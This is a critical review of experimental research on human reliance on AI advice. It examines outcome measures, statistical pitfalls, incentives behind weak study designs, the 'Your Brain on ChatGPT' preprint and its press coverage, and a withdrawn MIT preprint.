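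Feedback also gave participants some of the information that Hullman and colleagues say they need. Someone who follows the chatbot and then learns its answer was wrong has a reason to distrust it. Shaw and Nave argue that feedback should weaken reliance if people are mainly responding to how accurate the AI seems. Reliance on wrong answers did weaken considerably, although participants had only six puzzles with the chatbot to learn from. Some of what Shaw and Nave call surrender may therefore be ordinary trust in a tool that people had no reason to doubt.

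Shaw and Nave's label "surrender" describes a state of mind that their experiments didn't measure directly. When people consulted the chatbot and its answer was wrong, they counted following it as surrender and rejecting it for the correct answer as "cognitive offloading", meaning the strategic use of a tool while still thinking for oneself. They classified 73% of these cases as surrender. That category would include someone who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing. Someone who ignored the chatbot's answer could also be counted as offloading. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to a more accurate system can be the best choice.

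Other researchers already use the term "surrender". *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that students spent less time on maths problems and learned less, and interprets this as surrender "operating at population scale". Its data don't test whether Shaw and Nave's participants stopped thinking. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that Shaw and Nave didn't measure whether people would rather decline to answer.

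### Participants, practice and stakes

Shaw and Nave list the controlled setting, the single type of puzzle and the brief exposure to AI as limitations of their study, though Wharton Executive Education (2026) writes that their findings "carry significant implications for anyone managing people". Most research on reliance has similar limitations. In *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026) review the tasks used in recent studies and argue that the field largely overlooks realistic decision-making.

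Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance on AI. Twenty used novices, about 45% used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise, and seven simulated the AI. Half of the papers listed their participants or tasks as a limitation.

Novices often have little basis for rejecting an AI's answer. Someone who has never assessed a loan can't recognise a bad recommendation the way a banker might, so a high rate of over-reliance among novices is weak evidence about bankers. But expertise doesn't fully prevent over-reliance, since wrong suggestions seem to have misled even the very experienced radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

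Simulated AI gives researchers full control over the errors, but invented errors may be easier or harder to spot than those of real systems. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave the wrong answers that the puzzles are designed to make tempting, which probably made its errors unusually hard to catch. If researchers invent absurd errors, people will look better at oversight than they are. Saved mistakes from a real system give the same control and are less likely to be unusually easy or hard to spot, provided researchers select them by a stated rule.

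A small bonus for accuracy can make it sensible to follow the AI without checking. Suppose a crowdworker values their time at $12 an hour and needs 30 seconds to check a suggestion, so each check costs 10 cents of their time. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time and checking catches half of its errors, every ten checks produce one extra correct answer on average. A bonus of $0.20 per correct answer therefore makes each check worth only 2 cents, and the bonus would have to exceed $1 to cover the worker's time. Flat pay of any size gives the worker no financial reason to check.

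A doctor who misses a cancer faces far more serious consequences than a study participant who makes a mistake, so low stakes probably exaggerate over-reliance. But participants also know that researchers are watching them, usually judge only a few dozen cases and may suspect a trick, all of which may reduce over-reliance. A radiologist near the end of a long shift has more reason to be careful than a participant, but may be less able to be. It is therefore unclear whether experiments overstate or understate over-reliance overall, and raising participants' bonuses won't remove the bias.

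Lack of feedback can also affect the result. A person who uses the same system for months may learn which cases it gets wrong, but study participants often use an unfamiliar AI for half an hour and never find out which answers were right. Workplaces don't always provide feedback either. A bank, for example, never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan. Researchers should therefore give participants the same kind of feedback that people get in the job being studied.

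An artificial task is enough to find out whether an effect can occur, or to make a first comparison of two warnings. To estimate what will happen in real use, researchers need participants who do the job, errors from the system those participants will use, and consequences the participants care about. Researchers should also report responses to right and wrong advice separately, so that readers can weight them by their own system's error rate. They could test whether those responses stay the same as errors become rarer by randomly assigning people to AIs with different error rates and telling each group the true rate for its AI.

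## How the choice of outcome changes the verdict

Suppose an AI is right in 80% of cases on a two-option task, and researchers test a warning that reminds people to check its answers. Without the warning, people follow 90% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice. With it, they follow 75% and 40%. The warning looks helpful if the outcome is how often people follow wrong advice, but harmful if it is how often they follow right advice or how accurate their final answers are, since accuracy falls from 80% to 72%.

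| Outcome | Without the warning | With the warning | Effect of the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance (wrong advice followed) | 60% | 40% | Better |
| Under-reliance (right advice rejected) | 10% | 25% | Worse |
| Agreement with the AI | 84% | 68% | Unclear |
| Final accuracy | 80% | 72% | Worse |
| Right advice followed ÷ wrong advice followed | 1.5 | 1.9 | Better |

A team that reports only over-reliance can claim a 20-point improvement after the warning. Reporting accuracy as well would show that people matched the AI before the warning and did worse than it afterwards.

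In every 100 cases, the warning prevents four mistakes and causes twelve. It would raise accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than 43% of the time. With this AI, the warning is worth having only if following wrong advice does more than three times as much harm as rejecting right advice. That is unlikely for a program that sorts holiday photos, but it could be true of one that recommends drug doses, if a wrong dose can kill and rejecting a right one leads to a phone call to a pharmacist.

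### What the common outcomes miss

Trust questionnaires are easy to add to a study, but they predict behaviour poorly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their trust in an AI and their intention to rely on it correlated at 0.43 with how often they followed its advice, which means the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People also rely on AI for reasons unrelated to trust. Ibrahim and colleagues mention saving time, reducing workload and exploring what a system can do. Even a questionnaire that predicted behaviour perfectly would not show whether the advice people followed was right.

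Agreement with the AI also doesn't measure how many decisions are right. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) give the example of a person who follows seven of an AI's ten recommendations, an agreement rate of 70%, when seven of the ten are right. If the person rejects the three wrong recommendations, all ten decisions are right. If the person rejects three right ones instead, only four decisions are right.

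Counting how often people switch to the AI's answer measures its influence, but not whether that influence improved their answers. Suppose two people each disagree with the AI on ten yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right about five of them. Each person switches on five questions, so both have a switching rate of 50%. But the first switches on the five the AI got right and ends with ten right answers, while the second switches on the five it got wrong and ends with none.

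The over-reliance rate takes correctness into account, but participants can get a perfect score by ignoring the AI, so studies should report the under-reliance rate too. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported over-reliance, and only eight of those also reported under-reliance.

Final accuracy reflects both kinds of mistake, following wrong advice and rejecting right advice, but it can rise without any improvement in judgement. Suppose the AI is 80% accurate on a two-option task and people can't tell its right advice from its wrong advice at all. If they follow 60% of the advice, they will be 56% accurate. If they follow 80%, they will be 68% accurate. An explanation could produce that 12-point gain just by persuading people to follow the AI more often.

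Schoeffer and colleagues describe two hypothetical explanations that both raise people's accuracy from 50% to 60% with a 70% accurate AI. The first leads people to follow less advice and reject all of the AI's mistakes, while the second leads them to follow more advice and accept all of its mistakes. A hospital that cares about catching errors would want the first, but it couldn't distinguish the two by accuracy alone.

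A measure called "appropriate reliance" can have the same weakness. If the AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow more of both right and wrong advice will raise the score. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised an appropriate reliance score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

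Separate measures for right and wrong advice avoid this problem, though an explanation may improve one and worsen the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that people who saw explanations containing examples switched to right advice more often than people who saw explanations based on features of the case. They were also worse at resisting wrong advice than people who saw no explanation. Reporting only one of these results would have made the examples look simply helpful or simply harmful. Both estimates are very imprecise, with intervals of about 0% to 33% and 1% to 25%.

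Some studies replace the decision with a proxy task that is easier to score. For example, participants might read an explanation and predict what the AI will answer. A participant could predict every answer, including the AI's mistakes, without knowing which answers are mistakes. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) warned researchers about using proxy tasks and questionnaires to evaluate AI systems that provide explanations.

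### Time and self-reported benefit

Asking people whether AI helps them is easier than measuring it. The software developers in METR's first experiment believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time, but their tasks had taken 19% longer with it. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar gap on small tasks, such as adding two numbers or writing a thank-you message.

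The three preregistered experiments had 2,691 participants, a total that counts 307 people twice. The best-known result comes from the second experiment. In one part, 600 people predicted how long tasks would take alone and with help from either a chatbot or another person. In the other, 1,001 people each did four tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with the chatbot.

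| | Alone | With AI | Time saved by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted, all tasks | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Actual, all tasks | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Actual, easy tasks | 60.2 seconds | 70.2 seconds | −10.0 seconds |

The actual saving of 7.5 seconds was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). It is also an average of two different effects. If easy and harder tasks were equally common, AI must have saved about 25 seconds on the harder tasks and added 10 seconds to the easy ones.

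The gap between prediction and reality is far too large to be due to chance. People predicted their unaided times almost correctly, so a general tendency to underestimate how long tasks take can't explain it. However, everyone in the AI group had to send the chatbot at least one message, even for sums as simple as 27 + 56, and people spent longer writing prompts (49 seconds) than dealing with the replies (38 seconds). The people making predictions may have pictured a quicker tool. The result also applies only to tasks that take less than five minutes.

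Measuring effort instead of time makes the chatbot look better. On a seven-point scale, people rated their effort at 2.36 when they worked alone and 1.74 with AI, a smaller reduction than they had expected. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) describes the same pattern in a study of 1,237 people, who took equally long with and without AI but reported less effort with it. A company that wants more tasks done per hour and a worker who wants to be less tired in the evening could reasonably disagree about whether such a tool is useful.

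The randomised comparison is a better guide than the first experiment by Yu and colleagues, in which participants chose when to use AI. People who used AI in that experiment reported slightly more effort than people who didn't, which seems to contradict the randomised result, but they may have turned to AI for the tasks they found hardest.

What people say about their AI use also differs from what they do. On average, people said they would use AI for 33% of the tasks, whereas participants with a chatbot on the page used it for 47%. Yu and colleagues interpret this as people not realising how much they use AI. That goes a little too far, since the researchers asked people how they would prefer to do each task, and a different group did the tasks. They also counted a single prompt as use, even if someone sent it out of curiosity or to check a finished answer.

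### Three views of appropriate reliance

Researchers who agree that people should follow right advice and reject wrong advice still measure success differently. Raees and Papangelis sort the 22 studies into three views. Ten studies take the traditional view and compare the final answer with the AI's advice. Ten take the appropriateness view and consider only cases where either the person's first answer or the advice was right, but not both. Two take the dominance view and judge whether the AI's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful.

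Suppose a doctor misreads a scan, sees the AI make the same mistake and keeps the wrong answer. This is over-reliance on the traditional view and "detrimental reliance" on the dominance view. The appropriateness view excludes the case because the doctor's first answer and the AI's advice were both wrong. The table adds three other cases.

| First answer → advice → final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
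|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → wrong → wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Right → wrong → wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right → wrong → right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Wrong → right → right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |

In the last row, the AI corrects the doctor's mistake, but this still counts as "over-reliance" under the dominance view. Anyone who compares over-reliance figures across papers has to check each paper's definition of the term.

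The differences can be large. Suppose the AI is wrong about 20 of the scans a doctor reads. The doctor's first answer is also wrong on eight of them, and the doctor keeps all eight answers. On the other 12, the doctor starts with the right answer but switches to the AI's wrong one three times. The traditional over-reliance rate is 11 out of 20, or 55%, because it includes both the eight answers the doctor kept and the three the doctor switched. On the appropriateness view, the rate is 3 out of 12, or 25%, because it includes only the cases where the doctor started with the right answer.

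An appendix to the review by Raees and Papangelis gives another formula for over-reliance. It divides those three cases by all the cases where the first answer differed from the advice. If the doctor also initially disagreed with 20 of the AI's right answers, the rate is 3 out of 32, or 9%.

The 25% figure is the best of the three for judging the AI's influence, because it leaves out the eight mistakes the doctor had already made. But only a sequential design can provide it, and it doesn't measure any harm from false reassurance. A doctor who was unsure about a scan might have looked again or asked a colleague if the AI hadn't agreed.

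### How much people rely and how well they choose

When people with an AI do worse than the AI alone, they seem to follow it too little. Yet researchers who examine such results often find that most of the loss in performance came from following wrong advice, which they call over-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) resolve this contradiction in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* by separating how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it.

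They begin by setting aside the cases where the person and the AI give the same answer, since choosing between them makes no difference. In the remaining cases, the reliance level is the chance that the person chooses the AI's answer:

reliance level = P(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's own answer)

They then imagine a rational decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and knows how likely each answer is to be right in such a case. Always using whichever source is better overall gives the *rational baseline*. Choosing the better source case by case gives the *rational benchmark*, the highest score anyone could expect. The appropriate reliance level is how often the rational decision-maker chooses the AI. People over-rely if they choose it more often than that and under-rely if they choose it less often.

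The last ingredient is the best score that someone could get while following the AI exactly as often as the real participant did. It divides the participant's shortfall into two parts:

reliance loss = (benchmark − best score at that reliance level) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (best score at that reliance level − participant's score) / (benchmark − baseline)

Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree about whether each of 100 scans shows cancer, so whenever the AI is wrong, the doctor is right. Sixty of the scans are sharp, and the AI is right on 80% of them. The other 40 are blurred, and the AI is right on only 30% of them.

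| Strategy | Clear scans where the AI decides | Blurred scans where the AI decides | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the AI (baseline) | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Follow it on clear scans only (benchmark) | 60 | 0 | 76 |
| Best choice while following it 70 times | 60 | 10 | 72 |
| What the doctor does | 50 | 20 | 62 |

The benchmark is 16 right answers above the baseline. The doctor over-relies on the AI, following it 70 times when 60 would be best, but this loses only 4 right answers, a reliance loss of 25%. Following it on the wrong scans loses another 10, a discrimination loss of 62.5%. The doctor gets 2 more right answers than the AI alone, an eighth of the possible gain.

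A general warning would not help this doctor, who needs to know that the AI is bad at blurred scans. If the warning made the doctor follow the AI one-seventh less often on both kinds of scan, the reliance level would fall to the appropriate 60%, but the number of right answers would also fall, from 62 to about 59.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations hadn't improved participants' scores, and Bansal and colleagues suggested over-reliance as the reason. In the reanalysis, participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their scores only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

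They also reanalysed an experiment on fake hotel reviews, in which the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained very little by consulting them. Researchers who want to study complementarity should check for this in a pilot, because explanations can't produce a large gain when only a small one is possible.

The method's weak point is its benchmark. If every case is unique, researchers can't observe how often the AI is right in similar cases. The main reanalysis assumes someone could have known the observed results in advance, which sets a standard no person could meet and probably exaggerates the discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues also calculated a more cautious benchmark by grouping similar cases, and report that their conclusions held. This makes the split between the two losses credible for the Bansal experiment, though the exact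 percentages are less certain.

### Three attempts to improve reliance

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) recruited 400 crowdworkers and analysed data from 397. Each participant answered two LSAT questions and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o. Participants saw good and bad advice equally often.

One group saw the plain advice. The second saw it with a disclaimer telling them to verify the information, and the third saw it with the model's least certain words highlighted. The fourth saw the reasoning without the final answer, so they had to work out what the AI was recommending.

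The main measure was the ratio in the last row of this section's first table, calculated only for cases where the first answer differed from the advice. A ratio of 1 means people follow right and wrong advice equally often. These are the results for the LSAT questions.

| Advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Ratio | p-value for the ratio, compared with plain advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
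| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 | – |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 | 0.04 |
| With highlighting | 52% | 38% | 1.35 | 0.2 |
| Without the final answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 | 0.09 |

People in all three treated groups followed wrong advice less often. The groups given highlighting or no final answer also seemed to follow right advice less often, although those declines weren't statistically significant. Bo and colleagues conclude that such interventions reduce over-reliance but generally fail to improve appropriate reliance. "Fail to improve" may be too strong. The ratio rose in all three groups, and with only about 200 LSAT answers per group, half of them after wrong advice, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

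A higher ratio also doesn't guarantee better decisions. The imaginary warning raised it from 1.5 to 1.9 while accuracy fell by eight points. In this experiment, LSAT accuracy did not differ significantly between any treated group and the group with plain advice. The scoring may be part of the reason. Each question had five options, so the participant and the AI could choose different wrong answers. A participant who kept their wrong answer instead of switching to the AI's wrong answer counted as correctly relying on themselves.

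In the jar task, an estimate can move part of the way towards the advice, so the researchers had to decide how much movement counts as reliance. People relied on the advice in 80% of cases if any movement counted, 61% if they had to move more than halfway, and 33% if they had to adopt the advice almost completely. Leaving out the final answer raised the ratio from 1.07 to 1.18 under the first definition but lowered it from 1.32 to 1.01 under the second. Neither difference was significant, but a team that chose its definition after seeing the results could have reported either an increase or a decrease.

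Even the size of the errors depends on how researchers average them. People underestimated the jars' contents by 20% on average before the advice and by only 6% afterwards, but their typical distance from the true number, ignoring direction, went from 46% to 47%. The advice led more people to guess too high, and their errors offset the low guesses in the first average.

The other outcomes also conflicted. Participants who saw highlighting resisted wrong LSAT advice better than participants who saw plain advice, but they rated the advice less accurate and less helpful. Leaving out the final answer nearly doubled the relative time people spent on the advice in the jar task. The disclaimer added little time but was the only intervention that significantly improved the ratio.

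### More outcomes, more false positives

That improvement is weaker evidence than it appears. If an intervention has no effect, a test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive. Across 12 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. A study can reach 12 tests just by measuring three outcomes in four subgroups.

Bo and colleagues tested the ratio 12 times, once for each of three interventions on the LSAT questions and three times for each on the jars, using different definitions of reliance. One test was significant, with a p-value of 0.04. If no intervention had an effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 46%. The actual chance is probably lower, but still well above 5%, because the tests share a control group and the three definitions use the same answers. The paper doesn't describe any correction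 for multiple tests.

The p-values also appear to be one-sided, which means they cover only chance differences in the direction observed. None of the 36 in the results table is above 0.5, even where two groups have the same rate to two decimal places and a two-sided test would give a value near 1. If so, the two-sided p-value for the disclaimer would be about 0.08. This experiment doesn't establish that the disclaimer works, but it is easy enough to add that it deserves another test with more than two LSAT questions.

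There is stronger evidence that people follow wrong advice less often when they don't see a final answer. The p-value was 0.002 for the LSAT questions, and 0.004 and 0.007 under two of the three definitions for the jars. An effect that appears on two unrelated tasks is much harder to attribute to chance.

The simplest correction for multiple tests, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 12 tests, a p-value has to be below 0.0042. This keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5% or less, but the study then needs about 75% more people for the same power, or about 110 per group instead of 63 to detect an effect of d = 0.5. Researchers usually need fewer people if they choose one primary outcome in advance and present everything else as exploratory.

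The imaginary warning has real effects on both over-reliance and accuracy, so no statistical correction would settle the argument about it. Before collecting data, the team has to decide how many rejections of correct advice it would accept to prevent one mistake, and preregister that number along with the outcome. The warning is a success if the team would accept five rejections per mistake prevented, but a failure if it would accept only one.

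## Why weak designs persist and how preprints become headlines

A research team that recruits enough people, adds the right comparison groups and preregisters one outcome will usually publish less than a team that does none of this. Suppose two teams can each recruit 784 participants, and every warning they might test reduces over-reliance by d = 0.2. The careful team tests one warning and has an 80% chance of finding a significant benefit. The hasty team tests 13 warnings on 60 people each and has about the same chance of finding at least one. On average it finds 1.5 significant benefits and overestimates their size about threefold. If none of the warnings works, the careful team has a 2.5% chance of reporting a benefit and the hasty team has a 28% chance.

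If conferences prefer significant results, they will reward the hasty team even when both teams are honest, and its methods will look like the way to succeed.

Careful studies cost even more when the participants are experts. METR paid software developers $150 an hour in its first experiment. At that rate, an hour with each of 784 participants would cost $117,600, compared with about $9,400 at $12 an hour, a plausible wage for a crowdworker. This difference helps explain why so few studies of reliance use experts.

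Deadlines add to the pressure because CHI takes full papers only once a year. A team that discovers a faulty screening question a month before the deadline can rerun the experiment and lose a year, or submit the paper and list the fault as a limitation. Reviewers also look for originality, which favors new interfaces over replications. It is hard to tell how much this preference matters, because nobody can count the replications that researchers never attempted.

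AI models also change faster than careful studies can follow. This is a good reason to hurry when studying how useful a particular model is, but a weaker one when studying how people respond to wrong suggestions, because researchers can save the suggestions and show them to participants years later.

### One reader's account and the wider counts

In the blog post *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins (2025) describes reading hundreds of experimental papers in search of ideas for improving financial decisions. Fewer than 10% had data in an open repository. Collins emailed many of the researchers to ask for data and materials. About one in five, typically academics in economics, management and business schools, replied within a day, sent the materials and offered to help. Most of the others never answered.

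This is one reader's experience. Collins didn't draw a random sample or publish a list of the papers, and searching for practical ideas may have produced an unusual selection. Systematic surveys support Collins on data sharing but suggest a less bleak trend. *Transparency of CHI Research Artifacts* (Wacharamanotham and colleagues, 2020) surveyed people who had published at CHI in 2018 and 2019. The 460 respondents, about a third of those contacted, reported that sharing was uncommon, partly because researchers misunderstood its purpose.

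Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues (2023) compared random samples of 118 CHI papers from 2017 and 127 from 2022 on 45 criteria of ethics, openness and transparency. The later papers did better on 18 criteria, including 10 of the 17 for transparency, and no better on the rest. Collins found no improvement. Both surveys cover human-computer interaction as a whole, so the rate of data sharing in research on reliance could be higher or lower. Collins also calls preregistration negligible, but Agarwal and colleagues, Shaw and Nave, and Yu and colleagues all registered their experiments, though two of these papers appeared after Collins wrote.

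None of the policies that Collins quoted in June 2025 required researchers to share experimental data. CHI "strongly encouraged" supplementary materials, under a heading marked "Optional". NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, encouraged sharing code and new datasets, and the conference on Intelligent User Interfaces made supplementary material optional. The Association for Computing Machinery, which sponsors CHI, recommended sharing. Under a voluntary policy, researchers who share their data do extra work that mainly benefits other people, some of whom will be checking it for mistakes.

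Open data lets researchers reinterpret a study's results. Guo and colleagues could revise the original explanation of the law-test results only because they had the individual answers. Collins argues that data from abstract laboratory tasks are rarely sensitive, so posting them should take little effort. That is true of puzzles and jellybean estimates, but patient scans and private conversations need more protection.

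Replicating a study takes more than its data, because many experiments use a model and an interface built for that study alone. Collins found that the papers seldom gave enough detail to rebuild them. Psychology had a replication crisis because other laboratories could repeat enough of its experiments cheaply. A review by the Open Science Collaboration found that 36% of psychology papers replicated. Collins doubts that anyone will ever test research on people and AI this way, and expects practitioners to drop ideas that don't work.

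That may happen when failure is easy to see, as when a website compares two versions of a page. It is much less likely for oversight. A hospital that installs a useless warning won't notice the errors its doctors still miss.

Registered reports, which Collins mentions as an option in psychology, would remove much of the hasty team's advantage. Reviewers judge the plan before the researchers collect any data, so acceptance no longer depends on a significant result. But the process takes two rounds of review, which is hard to fit into an annual conference deadline.

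### Fifty-four essay writers and a brain-activity headline

The best-known recent example of a small study with a large audience is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), a preprint, which is a paper posted online before other experts have reviewed it. The researchers recruited 60 adults from five universities around Boston. Fifty-five attended at least three sessions, and the paper reports on 54. The researchers randomly assigned 18 people to write with ChatGPT, 18 to use a search engine without AI answers, and 18 to work without tools.

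Each participant wrote one 20-minute essay per session on a question from the SAT, an American college admission test. An electroencephalography (EEG) cap with 32 electrodes recorded electrical activity at the scalp. The researchers used these recordings to estimate connectivity, a statistical measure of how strongly activity at one electrode influences activity at another. They also interviewed the participants, analysed the essays' language, and had teachers and an AI grade the essays.

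Connectivity was strongest in the group without tools and weakest in the ChatGPT group. The interviews after the first session produced some striking differences.

| First session | ChatGPT | Search engine | No tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted a sentence from their essay correctly | 0 of 18 | 15 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Claimed full ownership of the essay | 9 of 18 | 6 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Claimed no ownership | 3 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 |

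Chance can't explain the difference in quoting, which is large enough to detect easily with 18 people per group. When first asked, 15 people in the ChatGPT group and two in each of the other groups couldn't quote anything correctly. Those counts give an F statistic, a measure of how much the groups differ relative to the variation within them, of about 26, but the paper reports 79.98. The same calculation reproduces the paper's figure for the quotes in the table, so the mistake seems to affect only one test, which is still highly significant when corrected.

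The quoting result is much harder to interpret. People who paste in a sentence didn't compose it and may never have read it closely. A comparison group that received a finished essay from another person would show whether the effect has anything to do with AI. In *Comment on*, a critique of the preprint, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) add that remembering a sentence is a poor test of understanding. Participants also had to summarise their arguments, which would have been a better test, but the preprint doesn't report the results.

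The search-engine group's results are a problem for the larger claim that mental engagement falls as people get more outside help. Its members quoted from their essays as well as the group without tools did. Fewer of them claimed full ownership of their essays than in the ChatGPT group, although none disclaimed ownership entirely.

The EEG results are harder to assess. Thirty-two electrodes give 992 directed pairs, so testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about 50 significant connections even if the groups didn't differ. Kosmyna and colleagues say they corrected for this "when multiple comparisons were involved", but Stanković and colleagues couldn't tell which tests that covered. They also point out that the ChatGPT group had stronger connectivity than the search-engine group in some frequency bands, and that a group with fewer significant connections doesn't necessarily have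 weaker brain activity.

Stanković and colleagues calculate that the design needed about 159 participants for 95% power. At the usual 80%, the same calculation gives about 100, still nearly twice the number the study had. A comparison of two groups of 18 has 80% power only for effects of about d = 0.93 or larger.

### The session behind "cognitive debt"

The claim that drew the most attention depends on an optional fourth session. Eighteen people came back, apparently nine from the ChatGPT group and nine from the group without tools, and the researchers swapped their conditions. Everyone wrote again on a topic they had chosen before. With nine people per group, an effect must be larger than about d = 1.3 to have an 80% chance of reaching significance.

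When former ChatGPT users wrote without tools in the fourth session, their connectivity was lower than the no-tools group's had been in its second and third sessions. Kosmyna and colleagues interpret this and other results as signs of "cognitive debt", in which relying on AI saves effort now but weakens critical inquiry and creativity later. But by its second session, the no-tools group had already practised writing unaided while wearing the EEG cap. The natural comparison for a first unaided essay is that group's first session, and the former ChatGPT users' connectivity was higher than that. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the familiar topic may have helped them. No participants kept the same tool in the fourth session, so the study couldn't show the effect of repetition alone.

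The behavioural evidence is also inconsistent. In their discussion, Kosmyna and colleagues report that 78% of the former ChatGPT users couldn't quote from the essay they had just written alone, compared with 11% of the people who had switched to ChatGPT. According to Stanković and colleagues, an earlier page of the same paper gives the opposite result for correct quotes. The finding would be the strongest behavioural sign of a lasting effect if it held, but readers can't rely on it while its direction is in doubt.

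According to the abstract, ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed" over four months. In that time, they wrote three 20-minute essays with ChatGPT, a total of one hour of use. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that people who let ChatGPT write for them engage less with the text at the time, but it provides little evidence about their abilities afterwards.

Kosmyna and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply to the critique. They said in 2025 that peer review had begun and could take up to two years. MIT's publication page still listed their work as a preprint in August 2026, and *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a tool for reflecting on AI use, cited it as one in September.

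### What the researchers and the headlines said

A week after the preprint appeared, TIME published *ChatGPT May Be Eroding Critical Thinking Skills* (Chow, 2025), although Kosmyna and colleagues hadn't tested critical thinking. The article does mention the small sample and the lack of peer review. Scientists were more cautious in Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, a reprint from *Nature*. Neuroscientist Adam Green noted that only 18 people took part in the last session and that returning to an old topic might use the brain differently. Kosmyna said in the same article that higher connectivity can indicate engagement, inefficiency or overload.

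In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) asked journalists not to write "dumb", "brain rot", "harm", "brain scans" or "terrifying findings". Fifteen months after the preprint, the website Sciencing published *Scientists Scanned ChatGPT Users' Brains In A Groundbreaking Study* (Betts, 2026), whose headline continues "The Results Are Horrifying". Betts does call the findings preliminary in the article.

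Some of the exaggeration came from the researchers and their institution. The preprint reports "a likely decrease in learning skills". Kosmyna told Chow that the team hadn't waited for peer review because a policymaker might soon introduce "GPT kindergarten", and that "developing brains are at the highest risk", though every participant in the study was an adult. MIT Media Lab's *Media Lab Brain Study on ChatGPT Sparks Global Media Coverage* then publicized the attention. Researchers who choose an alarming term and warn about children can't expect calm coverage just because they also list forbidden words.

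The experiments on persistence by Liu and colleagues went through a similar change. The paper's title, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, is already an unqualified general claim. Live Science's headline for *10 minutes is all it takes* (2026) was that AI assistance can "erode your motivation". The researchers measured skipped and solved problems minutes after people lost the chatbot, and the difference in skipping wasn't significant in the larger fractions experiment, which had the fairer exclusions. In the article, Grace Liu herself says only that people may develop weaker independent skills if AI "routinely" removes productive struggle.

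The title of Marcoccia and colleagues' paper is about people's willingness to say "I don't know", but The Next Web's headline, *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026), emphasises accuracy. The numbers are roughly right, but the headline omits the most important fact, which is that the researchers deliberately chose questions the AI nearly always got wrong. A reader could easily conclude that ordinary AI advice cuts accuracy by two-thirds.

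The article's summary also combines results from different groups. The fall in "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3% comes from one experiment, while the rise in confidence comes from unpaid participants in another, where such answers were much rarer even without AI. According to a subheading, money "barely helped", yet payment doubled accuracy with AI in the last experiment. The headline does match the account Valerio Capraro, one of the researchers, gave the press. He said that accuracy fell to a third and people were "twice as confident".

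### When the data themselves are in doubt

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a preprint by Toner-Rodgers (2024), had none of these obvious weaknesses. Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, described a company that had introduced an AI tool to more than a thousand materials scientists in random order. According to The Decoder, the paper reported that scientists with AI discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and that 82% of the scientists were less satisfied with their work.

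The Wall Street Journal, *Nature* and The Atlantic covered the results. Futurism's *More than just embarrassing* reports that the economist Daron Acemoglu called the paper "fantastic", and Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* reports that the European Central Bank and the Congressional Research Service cited it.

Acemoglu and David Autor, another MIT economist who had praised the paper, later reported concerns about it to the university. MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) said on 16 May that the university had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT had told Toner-Rodgers to ask the preprint server arXiv to withdraw the paper. He didn't, so MIT made the request itself. The server's administrators withdrew the paper on 20 May, citing concerns about the data and incomplete ethics approval. MIT kept the outcome of its investigation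 confidential, so outsiders don't know exactly what went wrong.

Data that may not describe real events are a different problem from a weak design. Readers can discount the first experiment by Liu and colleagues for its unequal exclusions, and can estimate how much difference those exclusions made, because people really gave the answers it reports. They can't make a similar adjustment to the Toner-Rodgers results, and a larger sample or a better control group wouldn't help. The right response is to give those results no weight, including the less flattering one about job satisfaction.

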